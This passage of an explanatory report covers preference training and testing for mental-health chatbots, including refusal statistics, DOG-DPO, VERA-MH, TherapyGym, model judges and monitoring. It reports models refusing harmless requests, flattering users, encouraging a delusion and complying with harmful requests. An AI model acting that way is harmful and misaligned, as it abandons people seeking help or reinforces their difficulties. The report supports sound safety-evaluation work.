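| IPO | 26.1% | 5.6% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.37 |

Suan refused only a fifth as many harmless requests as DPO did, but gave nearly twice as many harmful replies. Cherednichenko and Klypa call this the best trade-off, which may be true for a general assistant. Needless refusals are harmful in counselling too, since someone who is refused after mentioning self-harm may feel abandoned. But a model that gives harmful replies to more than one in nine malicious requests is far from safe.

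SafeDPO had the fewest harmful replies, but its low helpfulness suggests that some of its answers were harmless because they were useless. The comparison may also be unfair to the older methods. The researchers tuned Suan using some of the tests that appear in the results, while the other methods kept their default settings. The paper gives a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for DPO, 20 times the rate in the autism-therapy study and 400 times StageWell's. A rate this high could itself have made the DPO models refuse too much.

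Safety labels also leave the hardest decisions to people. SafeDPO requires a yes-or-no label for each reply, but this requirement does not resolve disagreements between psychiatrists about a reply. If a model writes only unsafe replies to someone with paranoid fears, SafeDPO discards every pair from that conversation, and the model learns nothing from it.

### Choosing pairs that differ

Another approach keeps ordinary DPO and selects the data more carefully. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selected 30,000 (11.6%) of 259,000 safety pairs drawn from five datasets. It represented each pair by the difference between the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected replies, which indicates the direction in which the pair would push the model.

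The method selects pairs that push strongly in different directions. For two pairs of equal strength, the measure of variety is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. It equals 1 for unrelated pairs, 0.19 when s is 0.9, and 0 for duplicates. A second pair that rejects the same sort of weapon recipe therefore adds little variety, while one about harassment may add a lot.

These results are for Llama 3.2 3B. Robustness is how often, on average, attempts to get harmful content failed. The other score combines tests of truthfulness and of handling toxic language.

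| Training data | Robustness | Truthfulness and toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.746 | 0.525 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 0.811 | 0.541 |
| 30,000 pairs chosen by DOG-DPO | 0.966 | 0.576 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 0.977 | 0.603 |

Training on the selected pairs achieved 95% of the full dataset's gain in robustness and 66% of its gain on the other score. A smaller Gemma model became more robust when trained on the selected pairs than on the full dataset. The advantage over random selection was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of 200 harmful requests, the original model complied with 102, the model trained on random pairs with 14, and DOG-DPO's model with 7.

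The same experiment showed the danger of choosing data by attack results alone. The 8B model trained with Selective DPO, which drops difficult pairs, resisted nearly every harmful request, but in one test it also refused 39% of the harmless ones.

DOG-DPO saves computing time but doesn't reduce the time clinicians spend labelling, because it selects from pairs that already have labels. It may also overlook the pairs that matter most in counselling. The researchers tested it on data in which the chosen and rejected replies usually differ sharply. Two warm replies that differ only in whether they ask about suicide might produce a small difference in the model's internal state, which would give the pair a low priority. The method also gives less weight to unusual pairs within a dataset, to avoid noise, and crisis conversations are unusual in most counselling data. A team could reserve a fixed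 share of its training set for crisis conversations and let the algorithm choose the rest.

### When preferences are the wrong target

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that preference training would be a poor basis for safety even if a model avoided all these problems and learned its raters' preferences perfectly. They accept that training on feedback has improved language models. However, raters assess isolated examples in an artificial setting, while many harms depend on who uses a system, for what purpose, and in what context. This criticism extends to DPO, which relies on the same kind of judgement.

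A man who talks to a chatbot every evening might gradually stop calling his friends, even if he receives a hundred replies that any clinician would choose over the alternatives. Preference pairs would not capture this harm because no single reply caused it.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study and GPT-4o's early testers seemed to prefer flattery. A model that learned such preferences more accurately would only flatter people more effectively.

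Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". Software can do so many things that its makers may never decide what it should or must not do. A general assistant writes notices, explains tax forms and responds to people who want to die. Its developers cannot write a full set of safety requirements for a job without boundaries, and asking raters to pick the more helpful or less harmful reply lets developers avoid trying. The researchers would rather start from the whole system, including the people it affects and the institutions responsible for it.

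The best defence of preference training is that an expert's preferences reflect professional knowledge. A psychologist who rejects a reply that reinforces a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born is drawing on years of practice, and comparing replies may be the easiest way to pass on knowledge that the psychologist could not write down as rules. This argument is convincing for tone, timing and other qualities that a reader can see in a reply. It is weaker for the reply's effects, because even an expert can only predict what will help. Checking that prediction means following up the people who received the replies, with their consent, to find out whether they slept, called someone or saw a doctor.

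## Testing the model before people rely on it

Following up the people who received a model's replies can show whether the replies helped, but by then the model has already talked to them. A team can find many serious faults earlier and more cheaply. This is a sensible order for the tests:

| Step | Test | What should delay the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis messages, checked against the hard constraints | Any breach |
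| 2 | Blind comparison with the untrained model and a prompt-only version | No clear gain over the prompt |
| 3 | Simulated conversations of many turns | Replies that become less safe as the conversation continues |
| 4 | Clinicians' review of a sample | Dangerous replies that the model judge passed |
| 5 | Harmless messages and general tasks | Needless refusals, or worse results than before training |
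| 6 | Monitoring in use | After release, a rise in failures should bring back the previous version |

The test conversations have to stay out of training, and so do close copies of them.

### What a clean result can prove

For the crisis tests, the team samples the model's replies to messages from people in danger and marks each reply pass or fail. Some messages should only hint at the danger, such as a request to find a cat a new home. The team should count the failures in these tests rather than average the scores.

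Suppose the model passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails in 1% of crises has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300 tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 tests without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. More generally, after n tests with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

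| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends partly on how many people use the model. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a service with 20,000 weekly users would have about 30 a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each had one conversation and the model failed in 1% of them, it would fail about 16 times a year. With a billion weekly users, it would fail 15,000 times a week.

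A single failure in 300 tests raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 1.6%. After correcting that failure, the team needs to test the model on new messages. Repeating the same 300 tests would not lower the figure, because the team has adjusted the model to them.

The formula also assumes that each test is a separate sample of the crises the model will face. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports how often recent models failed critically in 50 runs of the company's crisis test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no failures, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 4% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra failed in 18%. At least six other models failed in exactly 20%. That would happen if the runs repeated five scenarios and each of these models always failed the same one. If so, a score with no failures shows that a model handles those five situations reliably but reveals little about others. A team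 that can run 300 tests should write 300 different situations instead of running 30 situations ten times each.

### Comparing the model with simpler versions

The original model might also pass the crisis tests, so a pass doesn't show that DPO helped. The team should give the same conversations to the original model, the original model with a carefully written prompt, the DPO model and, if the project included SFT, the SFT model. Raters should see the replies in random order without knowing which model wrote them, and the team should correct the ratings for reply length.

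The prompt-only version matters most because a single added sentence did so well in the motivational interviewing study. If a prompt does as well as training, the team should release the prompted model rather than the trained one.

If raters prefer the DPO model in 55% of 200 comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be between 48% and 62%. A team needs nearly 800 comparisons for a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50%. It should also report results for crisis conversations separately, because a large gain in everyday warmth could hide worse performance in those conversations.

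### Simulated conversations

Exposing people in crisis to an unproven model would be unethical, so researchers have language models play the users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several turns, as replies that seemed supportive individually kept reinforcing the user's difficulties.

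VERA-MH, Spring Health's test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, uses 100 invented people. Belli and colleagues put 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The profiles also vary in age, isolation, recent troubles and willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each person in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team now tells them to write in character and to leave if the chatbot has nothing more to offer.

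A judge model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. They cover five aspects of safety: whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of an AI. For each aspect, the questions about the most harmful behaviour come first. A "yes" sets the rating, and the judge skips to the next aspect. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if no answer is "yes". Developers can therefore see which behaviour caused a bad rating, but not whether the chatbot also had less serious faults in the same aspect.

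With two judge models, a full run produces about 2,000 ratings. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a run cost about $220 per chatbot, which even a small team could afford.

They ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and charted how often each model received each rating on each aspect. The charts show where a model fails but make it hard to say which model is safest overall. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) had earlier reported "meaningful differences" between major commercial models, without publishing their scores. The test also showed a difference in style, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing about two and a half times as much per message as the simulated users, and Grok 3 nearly seven times as much.

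Spring Health has also tested its own assistant, which helps members prepare for a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that it scored 76 out of 100 at first and 82 after the company improved what the assistant offers between detecting a risk and handing over to a clinician. Mathew adds that even the first score was higher than those of general-purpose models. The test evidently helped the company find a weakness. But Spring Health co-led the test's development and then adjusted its product in response to the results, so the second score is weak evidence of how the assistant would do on an unfamiliar test. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a model to the published personas. A team using VERA-MH should write some of its own personas and save them for the final test.

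VERA-MH examines only the text of each conversation, not banners or handovers to human staff. It treats every conversation as separate, so it cannot show whether a product keeps track of despair a user expressed in an earlier one. The personas speak English and mostly reflect life in the United States. In Bentley and colleagues' study of an earlier version, clinicians gave mixed ratings of the simulated users' realism. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

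### Testing therapy skills as well as safety

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) tests a chatbot's safety and also the quality of its help, which VERA-MH deliberately leaves out. Its simulated patients follow profiles that describe a person's beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping. After a session of ten messages, five from each side, a judge model scores the chatbot on 11 CBT skills from 0 to 6, using a scale that supervisors apply to human therapists. The judge also checks for four failures: giving medication advice, and not addressing a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily life.

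Huang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the results are not direct evidence about DPO. They do show why a team has to measure skill and safety separately. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B, with skill rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third column shows the average of all four failure rates.

| Version and rater | Average skill | Average failure rate | Sessions that failed to address a crisis |
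|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, rated by clinicians | 0.10 | 38% | 50% |
| Trained, rated by clinicians | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| Untrained, rated by the model judge | 0.16 | 38% | 60% |
| Trained, rated by the model judge | 0.59 | 13% | 10% |
| Trained without a safety penalty, rated by the model judge | 0.53 | 43% | 70% |

Without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, the model became far more skilled but no better at handling crises. A team that measured only skill would have judged the training a success. The published rates for individual failures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each version had only about ten test sessions. The difference between 60% and 70% would then be a single session, but the gap between 70% and 10% is hard to dismiss.

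Huang and colleagues also compared eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the averages printed with the results, DeepSeek R1 scored highest (0.83), followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.78) and GPT-5 (0.76), but the paper's text ranks Gemini first. Every model's lowest score was for setting an agenda for the session. Untrained Qwen3 4B scored 0.29 here and 0.16 in the training experiment, which used a different model to play the patient and counted two fewer skills. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same chatbot.

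### When to trust a model judge

Both of these tests depend on a model judge. The largest check of such judges, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), compared four of them with psychiatrically trained experts. Both groups rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

The judges' scores were usually too high, especially for empathy, where they exceeded the experts' scores by 0.58 to 0.82 points. GPT-4o's empathy scores averaged 4.78, while the experts' averaged 3.96. If a team had set a pass mark of 4.5, it would have passed replies on GPT-4o's scores that failed on the experts'. A constant error matters less when a team compares two models, since it raises both scores.

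The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as the experts on guidance and informativeness, with a consistency of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. On safety, consistency ranged from 0.26 for o4-mini to 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all four estimates were very uncertain. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, so there was little difference for a judge to detect. A judge that ranks models well by their average scores could also still often choose the worse of two individual replies, and a team building preference pairs needs a judge to compare individual replies.

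Judges did better on narrower questions. With the VERA-MH rubric, the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. TherapyGym's judge matched experts on 99% of safety labels, but when failures are rare, a judge that never reports one can also match the experts on almost every label. Its average correlation with the experts on CBT skills was only 0.56.

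Reese and colleagues tested whether the majority answer from several models is more reliable than one model's judgement. Three models answered the study's seven yes/no questions about replies to people with psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. The majority answer reached 0.74, which was no better than the best model but much better than the worst. A team can only learn which model is best by comparing each one's answers with people's.

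The jury agreed almost perfectly with people on whether a reply suggested professional help (0.97), but much less on whether a reply encouraged or added to a delusion (0.34). In one serious case of encouraging a delusion, a user described having magical powers and being hunted by green shadows, and Llama suggested creating a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". The study had only 64 replies, so the figures for single questions are rough, but a team should not leave it to a model to judge whether replies encourage delusions.

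The judge should also come from a different model family than the one that labelled the training data, to avoid the shared blind spots that were a risk with PsyCoPref, and ideally from a different family than the model under test. Reese and colleagues chose judges that had written none of the replies. The $220 VERA-MH set-up uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o as judges, so it is less independent when it tests another Claude or GPT model.

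Before relying on a judge, a team should test it on conversations that clinicians have marked, including many known failures, and count how many of those failures it catches. If it catches 80% of them, 300 tests with no reported failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.25%, compared with 1% for a judge that catches every failure.

### Clinician review and needless alarms

Clinicians can't read every conversation, so they should read all those that a judge fails, all those on which two judges disagree, and a random sample of those that pass. The random sample matters most because it can reveal dangers that no judge noticed. Badawi and colleagues' experts needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten replies to one message, or roughly 80 to 170 hours for all 1,000 messages. Reviewing 100 messages would take one clinician a week or two of part-time work.

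The next check is whether DPO has made the model too cautious, as it did in the refusal experiments. An overcautious counselling model may ask about suicide when someone complains that an exam is killing them. VERA-MH lowers a chatbot's rating for raising an alarm in a clearly harmless conversation, and its ten people with no suicide risk help to detect this. But they supply only 20 conversations in a standard run, so even if the chatbot raises no false alarms in them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

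A team therefore needs a larger set of harmless messages that sound worrying. A nurse might ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller, a novelist might want help with a funeral scene, and a bereaved son might want to talk about his father's suicide. The model should help all three without lecturing them.

Training can also damage abilities that aren't specific to counselling. The team should repeat the tests it ran before training, using the same prompts and settings, and include any other languages the assistant's users speak. The assistant needs to follow instructions and remember what the user wrote 20 messages ago, but it doesn't need to be good at competition mathematics.

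### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT

OpenAI's October 2025 account of such testing is the most detailed that a large company has published. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated replies or gave advice. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its rules in real use.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that met the rules in automated tests: previous GPT-5, updated GPT-5 |
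|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

Improvement on three kinds of measurement is more convincing than improvement on one, but the size of the gain is less certain. The automated test results imply that failures on severe symptoms fell by 89%, from 73% of replies to 8%, while clinicians found a fall of 39%. The two figures use different older models as baselines, so they need not match. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to score it, which could make the automated scores higher than an outsider would give.

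The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If they had called half the replies undesirable, their kappa would have been only 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a 9% failure rate on suicide does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of such conversations in ordinary use.

None of this is evidence for DPO, which OpenAI's account doesn't mention. OpenAI credits further training and changes to the product.

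In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health support "unacceptable". It and a laboratory at Stanford Medicine had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots responded better than before to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still missed signs of conditions including anxiety, depression and eating disorders.

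Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate test on eating disorders. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. In the eating disorder test, some warning signs looked like dieting, discipline or an interest in fitness.

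These findings do not contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can improve greatly on the dangers its company defines and measures while still missing others. A team that trains on suicide and psychosis should therefore test the model on at least one condition it left out of training.

### Monitoring real conversations

Once people are using the model, the team has to look for failures among many ordinary messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a clinician who read 10,000 random messages would find about five such messages. A service therefore needs an automatic detector to choose conversations for review, even though the detector will raise some false alarms.

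The detector will miss some crises, particularly those expressed indirectly, which the model is also likely to miss. So reviewers should also look at conversations just below the detector's threshold, users' complaints, and sessions that ended abruptly after a sad remark. People need to know in advance that a reviewer may read what they write, even though this may make some of them less open.

Any change to the model, the system prompt or the detector can alter the results, so the team should record which versions produced each conversation. The team should also keep the previous version and decide before the release what would make them revert to it.

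### From good replies to better health

A rater who approves of a reply is predicting that it will help, and a clinical trial can test that prediction. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, which found significant improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. A randomised trial assigns the chatbot by chance, so the groups should otherwise recover at about the same rate.

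The Therabot trial is better evidence of benefit than any win rate, but it applies only to Therabot. A trial tests a whole product, including its instructions, its safeguards and any staff who supervise it. Another team can't assume that its own model will help people just because its replies look similar to Therabot's.

To learn whether DPO itself benefits patients, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two versions of the same product, one with the DPO model and one with a good prompt. The difference would probably be smaller than the difference between having a chatbot and having none. Halving the expected difference roughly quadruples the number of participants a trial needs, so few academic teams could afford such a trial.

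A trial of the chatbot should measure more than satisfaction, because people may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Researchers could ask participants about their symptoms, sleep, time with friends and whether they sought other care. They could repeat the questions some months later, when any dependence on the chatbot would have had time to develop.

Even a successful trial provides little evidence about rare disasters. If 200 people use a chatbot during a trial and none attempts suicide, the true rate over that period could still be as high as 1.5%. Clinicians therefore need to review alarming conversations during the trial and have a way to reach the participant the same day.
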